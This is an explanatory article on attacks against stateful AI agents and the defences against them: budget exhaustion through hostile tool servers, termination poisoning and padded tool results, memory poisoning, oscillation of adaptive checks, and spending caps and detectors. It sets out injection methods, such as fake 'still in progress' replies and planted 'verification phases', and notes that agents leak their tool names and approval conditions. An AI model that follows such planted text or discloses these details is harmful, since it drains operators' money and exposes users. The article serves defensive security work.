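# Attacks on stateful AI systems through their budgets, stored data and feedback loops, and the defences against each

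## What a stateful AI system spends, stores and adjusts, and how each can be attacked

A stateful AI system is a deployed system whose behaviour depends on something kept from earlier steps or sessions. It may keep a budget that runs down as it works, a memory that it writes and later reads back, or a setting that it adjusts in response to what it observes. A chatbot that discards each question after answering it has almost no state. Systems that carry out whole tasks usually have at least one of these kinds of state, and many have all three.

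An outsider can run down the budget, plant false information in the memory, or push the setting back and forth, all without breaking into a server or tampering with the model. *Agent-Fence*, a security evaluation of eight agent designs by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, assumes an attacker who can reach the system only through the channels meant to take in outside information: users' prompts, web pages, the output of tools, shared memory and messages from other agents. This access is enough for every attack described below.

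### How an agent works

An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it reasons, calls tools, reads the results and decides when to stop. For example, an employee might ask a company's purchasing assistant for forty office chairs. The assistant's software sends the model a block of text containing its standing instructions, the request and a list of available tools. The model replies with brief reasoning and a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function such as a search of a supplier's catalogue. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model judges that the task is finished.

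The model's context is all the text it receives at one step. Providers measure and bill text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The purchasing assistant starts each session with 4,000 tokens of context and takes 6 steps. Each step adds 1,500 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,000. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost $2 per million, and output tokens, which it writes, cost $10 per million.

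The model stores nothing between calls, so the software must resend the whole context at every step, and the input grows from 4,000 tokens at the first step to 11,500 at the sixth. Over a normal session the model reads 46,500 tokens and writes 3,000, which costs 9.3 cents for input and 3 cents for output, or 12.3 cents in total. (This example ignores the discounts some providers give for recently processed text.) Input makes up about three quarters of the cost, and most of it is text the model read at an earlier step.

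Persistent memory is stored text that an agent writes in one session and reads in later ones, whereas the context disappears when the session ends. The purchasing assistant might note that a certain supplier delivers late, or that the finance department wants separate invoices for furniture. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a leader of a large project on agent security, describes an industry drive to adapt agents through memory instead of retraining the model. As a result, risks that used to arise in a controlled training process now arise while the system is running and taking in text from outsiders.

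The purchasing assistant also has an automatic rule that adjusts how strictly it checks orders. Signs of trouble, such as mismatched invoices, make the checks stricter, and a quiet period relaxes them. This is a feedback loop because what the system observes changes how strict the checks are, which affects which orders go through next.

Many of the attacks described below use indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or email, and the agent then follows them. This works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and can mistake one for the other. The instructions need not be visible to a person. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind survey by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes commands hidden in a page's code, in its metadata or in the data of an image. It cites a 2025 experiment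 on 280 web pages in which hidden instructions altered a model's summary in 15 to 29% of cases, depending on the model. In another test it cites, simple injections partly took control of web agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but attackers achieved their full goal much less often. An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, so a loosely stated goal gives a higher rate.

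### Three attacks: on the budget, the memory and the feedback loop

Resource exhaustion makes the system use far more tokens, time, money or hardware than the task needs. For example, a supplier's page might make the purchasing assistant compare dozens of irrelevant products before it orders the chairs. The employee still gets the right chairs, but late, and the company pays for the extra comparisons.

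State corruption changes what the system stores so that it later behaves wrongly. It is usually called memory poisoning when the target is an agent's persistent memory. For example, a supplier's page might lead a company's assistant to record that the supplier is the company's preferred source for furniture. This has no effect until an employee asks for a desk and gets a biased recommendation. That employee's session contains no trace of the page that caused the bias.

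An oscillation attack makes an adaptive system switch repeatedly between settings, so that it is often in the wrong one. An attacker who can influence the inputs to the purchasing assistant's checking rule can trigger strict checks while honest orders are queuing, wait for the checks to relax after a quiet period, and then send the bad invoice.

| | Resource exhaustion | State corruption | Oscillation attack |
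|---|---|---|---|
| What it exploits | A budget: every step costs something | A write: outside content becomes stored data | A feedback loop: observations change a setting |
| Attacker's aim | Run up the bill, or slow or stop the service | Make later sessions act on false facts or planted instructions | Keep the system in the wrong setting at the moments that matter |
| Access needed | An account that can send requests, or control of content or tool results that the agent reads | Control of content that the agent may save, or a direct way to write to the store | Influence over the events that the rule measures, and a rough idea of its timing |
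| How long the harm lasts | Mostly as long as the attack; the money stays spent | Until someone finds and removes the false entry | As long as the attacker keeps pushing; whatever slipped through stays through |
| How it shows | More steps, tokens and delay per task, often with a correct result | Wrong behaviour in sessions whose own inputs look clean | Frequent changes of setting, with good orders held up and bad ones approved |

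Defenders should consider how long the damage from each attack lasts when setting priorities. An operator who notices a runaway session can stop it and prevent further loss, but a false memory entry continues to affect the system after the attacker has gone. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant in which text planted in long-term memory was still producing wrong answers weeks later.

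Real attacks can combine the classes. For example, an attacker could plant a memory entry that makes the assistant double-check every price with ten suppliers, draining the budget in each later session. This is both state corruption and resource exhaustion, so it needs both sets of defences. A spending limit would contain the cost but leave the entry in place, and removing the entry would not recover the money already spent.

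### Why a filter for harmful text can miss all three

Many deployed systems rely on a filter that checks each prompt, web page or reply separately for harmful content. Such a filter is useful because it can catch a crude hidden instruction, such as one to send money to a stranger. But in these attacks the harm is often not in the text itself, so the filter can miss it.

Resource exhaustion does harm through the total of many steps that each seem sensible, such as a purchasing assistant looking up one more price. State corruption may use an ordinary statement that happens to be false, such as one naming the company's preferred supplier, which a filter cannot check. Franklin and colleagues describe a variant in which the stored data is innocuous when the agent saves it and does harm only when the agent retrieves it in a particular later situation. An oscillation attack may involve no suspicious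 text, only genuine orders sent at chosen times.

Evidence from deployed systems supports this. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) draws on twelve months of work by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team had great success with what it calls session context contamination, in which data introduced early in a session biases the agent's later reasoning. Neither the first input nor any later step looked clearly anomalous by itself. Detecting the attack required analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems it tested could not do.

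Puppala and colleagues measured a similar contrast. They ran fourteen classes of attack against the eight agent designs, all using the same language model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct), and counted a break whenever an agent demonstrably overstepped its goal or its authority. Attacks on spending had the highest average break rate, at 0.62. Poisoned retrieval, in which false passages sit among the documents that an agent looks up, reached 0.47, while attacks centred on the prompt stayed below 0.20. This ranking needs some caution because the study also labels all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which requires a break in at least 30% of runs and is hard to reconcile with an average below 0.20. Removing parts of two agents gave firmer support for the role of state. Without persistent memory, breaks from poisoned retrieval and manipulated planning fell by up to 35%, and without automatic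 retries, exposure to spending attacks fell markedly.

### Where the published catalogues place these attacks

Defenders often work from public lists of known risks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes the best-known one, which lists ten risks for applications built on language models. Its entry on spending, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers applications that let users run the model excessively and without control. This includes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker uses pay-per-use pricing to inflict a ruinous bill. The entry recommends limits on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts and caps on queued actions. It also covers copying a model by querying it many times, which is theft rather than resource exhaustion. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August, and unbounded consumption moved from tenth place to sixth,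 according to the order given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

The attacker in OWASP's 2025 entry is mostly a user who sends too much. ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes a different route under *Agentic Resource Consumption*. The attacker uses prompt injection or poisoned tool data to make an agent run expensive tool calls, send queries that trigger many more, or delegate tasks to itself in a loop. This attacker needs no account. For the purchasing assistant this route is more worrying, because the session that runs up the bill belongs to an honest employee, and a quota meant to stop a flood of requests from one user may never take effect.

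The catalogues agree most on memory. OWASP's separate list for agents, presented by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, has memory and context poisoning as its sixth entry. Franklin and colleagues devote one of their six classes of trap to memory and learning. Microsoft included memory poisoning in the first version of its taxonomy, in April 2025, and a year later reported encountering it frequently, often in combination with indirect prompt injection. A single successful injection was enough because the agent itself carried the planted instructions into later sessions. None of the seven categories Microsoft added in 2026 covers budgets or feedback loops.

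Feedback loops get the least coverage. The eighth entry in OWASP's list for agents is cascading failures, in which a single fault spreads and grows across linked agents. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and start shutting services down, so the organisation causes its own outage. *OWASP ASI08*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, includes under this entry a pattern called feedback-loop amplification, in which agents that rely on each other's outputs reinforce an error. Franklin and colleagues describe two related traps. One synchronises many similar agents so that they all demand the same scarce resource at once, and the other disturbs a fragile balance so that agents trigger each other. They place both among the more theoretical threats, which they expect to emerge as agents become more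 numerous.

These entries describe many agents escalating in one direction. None of them closely fits an attacker who drives a single system's adjustment rule up and down, as with the purchasing assistant's order checks. Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide from another security vendor, comes closer and lists resource exhaustion, state corruption and oscillation. It treats them as forms a cascade can take, however the cascade began, so it gives little detail on who could start one deliberately or what access they would need.

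The gap may have a common cause. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared sixteen security frameworks with a list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They argue that most of the frameworks assume that a system keeps nothing between requests and that a defender can recognise a hostile input when it arrives. Both assumptions fail for the attacks described here. OWASP's work on agents scored highest for coverage, at 65.3%, but the scores are a rough guide at best because a language model helped to generate the threat list and the researchers did the scoring themselves. Even a defender who has covered every item in the best of these frameworks may not have considered who can influence the settings that the system adjusts automatically.

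### The adaptive adversary

Defences need to be tested against an adaptive adversary, an attacker who knows the defence and redesigns the attack to get around it. If the company stops every purchasing session after ten steps, the attacker aims for nine in every session. If a filter blocks hidden instructions, the attacker puts the false claim in an ordinary quotation. If the checking rule can change only once an hour, the attacker sends the bad invoice just after the checks relax.

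It is reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the defence, even though companies do not publish their spending limits or checking rules, because Microsoft's red team found that agents often disclosed such things themselves. In many of its most damaging attack chains, the team first extracted details of the system, often just by asking for them. These included the names of the system's tools, its interface to memory and the conditions under which it asks a human for approval.

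## Work out what an outsider can make the system spend

Before setting a spending limit, a defender needs to know how much an ordinary session uses and how much an outsider could make the same session use. The amplification factor is the second figure divided by the first, and it can be calculated from steps or from money. Published factors range from about 2 to more than 14,000, largely because researchers count different things and use different baselines. Defenders can usually get a better estimate by calculating spending from their own system's numbers and using published experiments to judge which of those numbers an attacker can change.

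### The cost of a session

At the first step the model reads the starting context, which is C tokens long. Every step adds d tokens, so at step k the model reads C + (k − 1)d tokens. Adding this up over n steps gives:

input tokens = nC + dn(n − 1)/2

The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. For the purchasing assistant, C is 4,000 and d is 1,500. At six steps the two parts are nearly equal (24,000 and 22,500 tokens), and from the seventh step the second part is larger.

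Six steps cost about $0.12, including output tokens. Sixty steps cost $6.09, made up of $5.79 for 2,895,000 input tokens and $0.30 for 30,000 output tokens. Ten times the steps therefore costs about fifty times as much, if the provider gives no discount for text it has already processed. A company could ignore $6.09 on one order, but a hostile supplier's page can affect every session that reads it, and a thousand such sessions would cost about $6,090 instead of $123.

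An attacker can try to increase the starting context, the tokens added per step, the number of steps, or the amount the model writes. Writing costs five times as much per token here as reading.

### One very long answer

The earliest attacks lengthened a single computation. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces these back to sponge examples, inputs designed to make a language or vision model use as much time and energy as possible. Later attacks stopped language models from ending their answers, which is easy to notice because the user receives pages of irrelevant text.

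Attacks on reasoning models are harder to see. These models write out intermediate working before they answer, and the provider charges for that working as output but often hides it. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted unrelated puzzles in material that an application retrieves, together with a pretext for solving them. The model worked through the puzzle and then answered the user's real question. Reasoning tokens rose 13-fold on FreshQA and 46-fold on SQuAD, two sets of factual questions, and 12-fold on MuSR, a set of longer reasoning problems, while the answers generally stayed correct. A 2026 revision added coding agents, where the increase reached 17-fold.

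A puzzle's difficulty for people was a poor guide to how many tokens the models used on it. Three reasoning models averaged 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku, but only 8,923 on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a Sudoku takes more tokens because it has many small steps that the model can check and redo. They also point out that users of free or flat-rate services have little reason to notice the extra tokens, since the operator pays for them.

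Providers and operators can cap the length of each answer, which limits the output this kind of attack can force. But an agent writes a new answer at every step, so over n steps an attacker can force up to n times that much output.

### Longer chains of tool calls

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, used this property against agents connected to hostile tool servers. The servers followed the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. The researchers changed only text that the agent reads, in the descriptions of the tool's inputs and the server's messages. When an agent called the tool, the server replied that the job was still in progress and asked the agent to call again with a long piece of filler as input. After a set number of calls, the server returned the genuine result and the agent finished the user's task.

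The tests covered six language models and 464 queries from two benchmarks, ToolBench and BFCL. Under attack, the models averaged between 57,255 and 90,298 tokens per query, with more than 60,000 in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The agents usually still gave correct answers. An attempt counted as successful only if it produced the long chain and the agent completed the task, and success rates ranged from 76% to 96%. Without the attack, the agents completed between 84% and 100% of tasks.

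The best-known result is an increase in output of up to 658 times. Mistral Large produced this result on BFCL, writing 57,255 tokens under attack and 87 without it. The ratio is so high because the normal answer was so short; 57,255 tokens was the smallest output under attack in the experiment. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack on ToolBench, but its normal answers were longer, so the increase was only 66 times.

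The cost measure also counts only output tokens. Most real agents read far more than they write, which makes their normal sessions more expensive and the ratio smaller. If an attacker made the purchasing assistant write an extra 10,000 tokens at each of its six steps, the extra output would cost $0.60 and rereading it at later steps would cost $0.30. The session would then cost $1.02, about eight times the normal price. A defender should base budget calculations on the 60,000 tokens rather than the ratio of 658.

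Zhou and colleagues ran the agents in a simulator with placeholder tool results and chose only tasks that need one tool and one user request. Agents might behave differently on longer tasks with several tools.

A test in a working agent system gave much lower factors. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) packaged a similar scheme as a skill, an add-on with written instructions, for the agent software OpenClaw. Across three commercial models, total input rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4 compared with a normal request to the same system. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest increase, and its cost per request rose from about $0.02 to $0.29 at list prices. It wrote at most 1,273 tokens in the runs reported, so nearly all the extra cost came from reading its growing context.

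The models also avoided some of the work. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a short script to produce the filler, and its input stayed close to 150,000 tokens however much filler the skill required. That was still almost three times its normal input, because it had to make the sequence of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the worst single outcome. In the heaviest setting, it used more than five times its normal input, cost about $1.01 instead of $0.19, and did not return the expected result.

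A malicious skill can raise the cost of sessions that never use it. Dong and colleagues note that OpenClaw puts the instructions for every enabled skill into the context at every call, which raises C for all tasks. OpenClaw can also run skills unattended on a schedule. The researchers switched this off to limit their own bill, so the effect of scheduled runs remains unmeasured.

### A task that never seems finished

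The model uses its context to judge when the task is complete, so an attacker can plant text there that makes finished work look unfinished. The text might suggest that the research so far is incomplete, or that some rule requires another round of checks. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this termination poisoning in *LoopTrap*. The attack doesn't change the tool's behaviour or require a false answer.

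The researchers built eight agents that differed only in their language model and gave them 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that usually require several steps and tools. LoopTrap, their automated attack, first runs an agent eight times on trivial questions, keeping the runs short. Four runs are clean and four contain planted text. Comparing them shows whether staged plans, apparent authority, requests for verification or instructions to check the checks lengthen that agent's runs most. LoopTrap then writes text to suit the agent and the task, revises it after a failure and keeps successful versions for reuse.

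LoopTrap made the agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average, and 25 times as many in the worst case. Fixed texts averaged 2.33 times. LoopTrap's averages for individual models ranged from 2.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.31 for Gemini 3 Pro. Within twenty rounds, it at least doubled the steps for 86% of agent-task pairs. An attacker would therefore need repeated access to the target agent, or to a close copy, to get the same results.

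In one example, GPT-4o had to find which two countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have capitals furthest apart. It normally took six steps. Planted text that divided the task into phases of checking raised this to 24, and in most of those steps the model searched one website after another for a table of distances. It gave the same answer as in a shorter run.

Planted text lengthened tasks less when the agent could check whether it had finished. Text that claimed authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics, where the agent can test its answer. Text that praised the agent and encouraged it to continue multiplied them by 3.71 on history questions and 1.68 on science. Operators can apply this to some extent by writing instructions with a checkable ending. Software can check whether an agent has completed "Order forty chairs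 from an approved supplier for under $150 each", whereas "find the best deal on chairs" could justify another search at any point.

Xu and colleagues also report that total token use rose 3.93 times, without separating input from output. For each of the eight agents, the increase in tokens was about 1.1 times the increase in steps. If the count included the whole context at each step, token use would normally grow much faster than the number of steps. The figure therefore seems to exclude most of the text that the model processes again at each step, although an agent with a very large starting context could also show a nearly proportional increase.

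The bill could rise to much more than 3.93 times its usual amount. If the purchasing assistant took 3.57 times its normal number of steps, it would take about 21 steps and cost $0.90, seven times the usual amount. In the worst case, 25 times the normal number, it would take 150 steps and cost about $35, if the model accepts a context of more than 225,000 tokens. These costs are calculated from the formula, because the experiment used simulated tool results and mainly measured the number of steps.

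### Tool results that the provider charges for again

An attacker can also raise the cost without adding any steps. If a tool returns B extra tokens at step k of an n-step session, the model reads them again at every later step, so they add B(n − k) input tokens by the end. A supplier's page that puts 20,000 unnecessary tokens into the purchasing assistant's first result adds 100,000 input tokens over the remaining five steps. These cost $0.20, more than an entire normal session.

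Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, derive the same formula for total input and demonstrate the effect in a small test. An agent had to retrieve a three-page document, and the researchers added about 400 tokens of padding to some results. Padding only the first result made each of the next three model calls 404 to 407 tokens longer than in a normal session. Padding every result made the excess grow from 404 to 812 and then 1,214 tokens. The agent found the right information in all eight sessions.

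In this scenario, the attacker controls the answers from a remote service that the operator has already approved. The attacker needs no access to the operator's software or its account with the model provider. A company that checks which tools its agents may use can still be exposed, because the check covers the service's identity but not how much text it may return.

The main experiment combined large results with requests for further calls, though some versions aimed at long answers instead. The 69 attack sessions with a known price cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most. Nine ordinary sessions cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most, but they used a different task, so the ratio of the two averages is not a reliable amplification factor. When Zhang and colleagues held both kinds of session to four model calls, the most direct attack raised the cost by only 25% to 31%.

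Most of the danger therefore comes from combining large results with a longer session. Across the models and attacks tested, the increase in input correlated closely with the number of steps (0.79). With Llama 3.3 70B, sessions under the most direct attack ended within two steps and caused little repeated reading. An attack that kept its early results small lasted longer and caused about seventeen times as much.

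The same study reports a maximum factor of 14,293, which is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call. Even a session with no attack can score well above one by this measure. The purchasing assistant's normal order scores 11.6. Its sixty-step session scores 724, although that session costs only about fifty times as much as the normal order. The factor reflects how long a session ran and how much its context grew, so it should not appear in a budget as a multiple of normal cost.

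*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) lists error-induced loops, along with persistent context and large tool outputs, as ways to amplify token use. An agent that receives an error will often try again, and each attempt adds the failed call and the error message to the context. Consistent with this, Puppala and colleagues found that agents without automatic retries were much less exposed to spending attacks.

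### What caching changes

Many providers offer caching, which means they store the results of processing a context and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. The table shows how caching changes the purchasing assistant's costs, assuming that cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price. Defenders should replace that rate with the one in their own contracts. The multiples compare each session with a normal one under the same pricing.

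| Session | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order, 6 steps | $0.12 | $0.06 |
| One step with 10,000 extra reasoning tokens, not kept in context | $0.22 (1.8 times) | $0.16 (2.7 times) |
| 20,000 extra tokens in the first tool result | $0.32 (2.6 times) | $0.12 (1.9 times) |
| 10,000 extra tokens written at every step and kept in context | $1.02 (8.3 times) | $0.78 (13 times) |
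| 24 steps | $1.14 (9.3 times) | $0.29 (4.9 times) |
| 60 steps | $6.09 (50 times) | $1.05 (17 times) |

Caching lowers every bill and greatly reduces the extra cost of long sessions. The cost still grows faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads the earlier text at each step, though at a lower price. Output gets no discount, so attacks that make the model write more become more expensive relative to other attacks. An operator who depends on caching should watch especially for long reasoning and long tool requests.

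In the OpenClaw measurements, the benefit of caching varied by model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 91% of the input came from the cache in normal use and in the heaviest attack. If cached text cost a tenth of the usual price, the attack would still multiply the input cost by about 16, because the discount reduces both bills by the same proportion. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, most of the additional input was cached, so the discount would lower the factor from 2.87 to 2.25. Dong and colleagues calculated their dollar figures without a cache discount, so those figures are upper limits.

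Zhang and colleagues did account for the discount in one comparison, using tasks whose tool results contained a lot of material the agent did not need later. Keeping the full results in the context made sessions 21% to 36% more expensive than dropping or compressing them.

### Crowding shared hardware

An attack can also slow the service for other users. A model server handles requests from many users together, and each running request takes up memory on the graphics processors (GPUs). The amount grows with every token the model reads or writes.

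Long answers alone do little harm to other users. Wang and colleagues tested this on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Even when half to three-quarters of requests were hostile, normal users waited only 3% to 6% longer for the first token of their answer. The server can admit a new request whenever another finishes, so a long answer occupies one place and leaves the others available.

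When the memory is full, however, new requests have to wait, and the server interrupts some running requests and later repeats part of their work. Wang and colleagues developed an attack that fills the memory and then adds just enough load to keep it full. The attacker can estimate how full the memory is from the speed of the replies, because replies to all users slow down together. The average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds with Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 to 98 seconds with Gemma 3 12B. The attacker's tokens cost less than a dollar in each case, at the prices assumed in the study.

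These figures come from small models, mostly on a single GPU, and from default settings that don't limit how much memory one customer can use. An attack of the same strength no longer worked when the model was spread across eight GPUs. A large provider with per-customer limits should be much harder to crowd out than a company running its own server on default settings.

In that attack the attacker pays for the tokens, but with a hostile tool server, the victim's own agents fill the memory at the victim's expense. Zhou and colleagues also measured this, on a server with eight GPUs handling 25 queries at a time. The memory in use for running requests rose from less than 1% to a peak of between 35% and 74%. An ordinary workload on the same hardware slowed by roughly half on average, and by 66% in the worst case. For companies that host their own models, the possible damage therefore includes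 slower service for other staff and customers. For companies that buy access from a provider, the damage is more likely to be a larger bill.

### Malicious cases and accidental loops

Researchers made all the attack measurements above using their own accounts or test systems. The measurements show what an attacker could do but not how often attacks happen. Zhang and colleagues say they did not estimate how common their attack is or what would motivate someone to carry it out.

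Runaway costs can also arise without an attacker. Xu and colleagues cite an article in the trade outlet AnalyticsWeek for the claim that a company's agent, stuck in a reasoning loop, can use up thousands of dollars of computing in an afternoon. Their account involves no hostile party, so it should not count as a documented attack. It is weak evidence even for accidental losses, because they give no company name or date.

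An attack and a design fault are hard to tell apart from a bill, since both add steps and tokens and often still produce a correct result. The text just before the extra steps is more useful evidence. If a web page, skill or tool result contained a request for work that the user's task did not need, it is reasonable to suspect an attack. If the agent repeated a search after a genuine timeout, or kept revising an answer to a vague request, a design fault is more likely. A hostile server can fake a timeout, so the operator may also need to ask the service's owner whether the error was real. The operator can make these checks afterwards only if the logs include the tool results as well as the token counts.

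## Cap spending and decide what happens at the cap

A spending cap limits the loss from an attack even if nobody notices the attack. Suppose the purchasing assistant handles 1,000 orders a day at about $0.12 each, and an attacker makes a tenth of them take sixty steps, which raises their cost to about 50 times normal. The day's bill is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 50) = 5.9 times normal, or about $720 instead of $123. If software stops every session at 5 times the normal cost, the bill is at most 0.9 + (0.1 × 5) = 1.4 times normal, or about $172.

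Even with the cap, 100 orders a day fail if the attacker keeps each session busy until its budget runs out. Operators therefore have to decide both how high to set the cap and what the system does when a session reaches it.

### Which limits to set

Each kind of limit contains some attacks and leaves others open, so most operators will need several.

| Limit | What it contains | What it leaves open |
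|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per call | One very long answer | Many calls; with some providers, hidden reasoning |
| Steps or tool calls per session | Long loops | A few expensive steps |
| Size of each tool result | Text that the model rereads at every later step | Many results of modest size |
| Spending per session | The total cost of one task | Many sessions; tasks that fail at the cap |
| Spending per user | One account that sends too much | Attackers with many accounts; hostile pages that honest users' agents read |
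| Spending per day | The whole bill | An attacker who uses up the day's money for everyone |

A limit on steps is a poor substitute for a limit on money, because steps cost more as the context grows. The twentieth step of a purchasing session costs over five times as much as the first. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a retry loop with a spending target of $0.0054 in three agent frameworks that count steps or turns. With Claude Haiku 4.5, spending exceeded the target by up to 1,395%.

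Khan reports that a limit on output tokens does not cover the hidden reasoning of reasoning models, and recommends using the provider's own control on reasoning as the main limit for these models.

Limiting the size of tool results reduces rereading, but the agent may need the text that the software removes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, using models from two providers. When the software deleted old results, the agent completed 2 of them with each provider. When the software replaced old results with short summaries made by fixed rules, the agent completed 10 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other.

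Per-user limits are weakest against outsiders. Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIELD* that an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. If the attack comes from a web page, the limit locks out the employee whose agent read the page.

### Why the limit must sit outside the model

The software that sends the model's calls can enforce a spending cap of $0.60 by counting tokens and stopping calls when the cap is reached. Telling the model to stop at $0.60 is a weaker defence, because the attacker's text may override that instruction and the model can't reliably tell how much it has spent.

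A spending cap works only if the agent has no other way to make calls. In Chen and colleagues' Bounded Autonomy design, a gateway holds the passwords for the model and the tools, and every call has to pass through it. Calls that check the agent's work or try to repair a failure also count towards the cap.

Retries need to share the original order's budget. If the purchasing software reruns a failed order three times and lets each run spend up to 5 times the normal cost, an attacked order can cost 20 times the normal amount. If a tenth of orders are attacked, the total bill rises to 2.9 times normal, compared with 1.4 times under a shared budget. Chen and colleagues prevent this by attaching the budget to the piece of work, so restarting the agent, renaming the work or handing it to another agent doesn't increase the budget.

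Agents can also overspend by accident. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases from the public issue reports of 21 open-source projects, dated 2023 to 2026. The largest loss was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's Claude Code spent $235 in four days. In a wider set of 110 entries, which includes missing features as well as losses, retry loops were the largest group, with 27, though two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the entries. Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. The collection doesn't measure how common overruns are, because Khan searched for projects that had reported them.

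Operators cannot rely on tool makers to supply the limit. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for tool servers and their connections. Only 17 contained any limit on context size, request rate, loops or spending, and only one limited spending. When the researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of a widely used tool-connection library, the maintainers replied that the application running the agent is responsible for limiting what goes back into the context.

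### Reserve the money before each call

Software that adds up the cost after each call detects an overrun only after the call that caused it. Khan found that two common kinds of spending monitor each let through one call that broke the cap. One call may not matter when an agent works alone, but several agents sharing a budget can overrun it badly. Each agent checks the balance, finds enough for its own call and spends it before the others have recorded their spending. In Khan's test, agents sharing an unprotected counter exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, but never did so when a lock let only one agent at a time check and change the counter.

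Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by reserving the highest possible cost before each call. The sixth step of a purchasing session shows how this works, if the operator allows up to 2,000 output tokens per call:

1. **Reserve.** The software counts 11,500 input tokens and adds the 2,000 output tokens, so the call can cost at most $0.043. It sets this amount aside. If the budget holds less, it does not send the call.
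2. **Dispatch.** The software records that it is about to send the call and then sends it. If the connection fails and the outcome is unclear, the $0.043 stays reserved until the software finds out what happened.
3. **Settle.** The model writes only 500 tokens, so the call costs $0.028. The software records that cost and returns $0.015 to the budget.
4. **Release.** The software checks the result and any effects of the call before it passes the result to the agent.

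A session therefore needs a slightly larger budget than it spends. The amount it needs is the highest value, over all its calls, of:

cost of the calls already made + reservation for the next call

The first five steps of a normal order cost $0.095. Adding the $0.043 reservation for the sixth gives $0.138, although the whole order actually costs $0.123.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, extends the same idea to agents that delegate work. It charges each expense to the agent that incurred it and to every agent above it in the chain, so an agent can't escape its limit by creating helpers. If the outcome of a call stays unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full amount reserved for the call.

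The guarantee holds only if the reserved amount is a true maximum. Hidden reasoning or a poor estimate of the input can push the actual cost above it. If a provider reports a higher cost than the reserved amount, Chen and colleagues' software stops the whole run. Cautious estimates can make the software refuse a call that the budget could have covered. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Exact counting came close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

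### Detecting abnormal use

A cap takes effect only after the money has been spent, so operators will also want to detect attacks earlier. Zhou and colleagues tested several common detectors against their hostile tool servers, which lead an agent through a long series of calls before returning the correct result.

The researchers first tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Such filters are good at catching gibberish. They set the threshold at the highest score of any genuine tool description, which was between 39 and 94 depending on the scoring model. The attack scored between 11 and 15 and passed easily because it consisted of fluent text and orderly lists.

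Zhou and colleagues next asked the agent's own model whether it should abort suspicious behaviour, and gave complete session records to two safety judges, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. All three flagged less than 3% of these attacks, although they often caught attacks that planted unrelated puzzles instead. They explain that the long calls looked like a required part of the tool's procedure. The judges had been built to find harmful content, and the sessions contained none.

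Limits on tokens and tool calls did bound the cost. But even under tight limits, the attack succeeded against most of the models, because it adapted to the limit and used as much of the allowance as possible. An attack counted as successful only if the user's task was also completed, so an attacker can evidently stay just below a cap, let the user get a correct answer and make the operator pay for nearly the full allowance each time. The calculation at the start of this section therefore assumes that every attacked session costs as much as the cap allows.

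*SHIELD* tries to detect prompts that would use excessive resources before the main model reads them. It compares each prompt with a database of known attacks, then searches the prompt for fragments of known attacks. If neither check finds a match, a separate language model judges the prompt. The first two checks take 97 and 63 milliseconds, and the third takes 1.6 seconds. When an attack gets through, another agent tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the main model, finds the part responsible and adds it to the database.

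Sivaroopan and colleagues scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. On AutoDoS, an attack written as a sensible-looking request with very many subtasks, *SHIELD* scored 100, an earlier filter based on a language model 88 and a perplexity filter 37. On three attacks that contain meaningless text, *SHIELD* scored between 95 and 100, and the perplexity filter did about as well, scoring slightly higher on one.

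These results cover only prompts that users send, so they do not show whether *SHIELD* would recognise a hostile tool server or web page. The researchers had also put fifteen examples of each attack in the database before the test. The operator may have to pay for the first successful attack of a new kind before the system learns from it.

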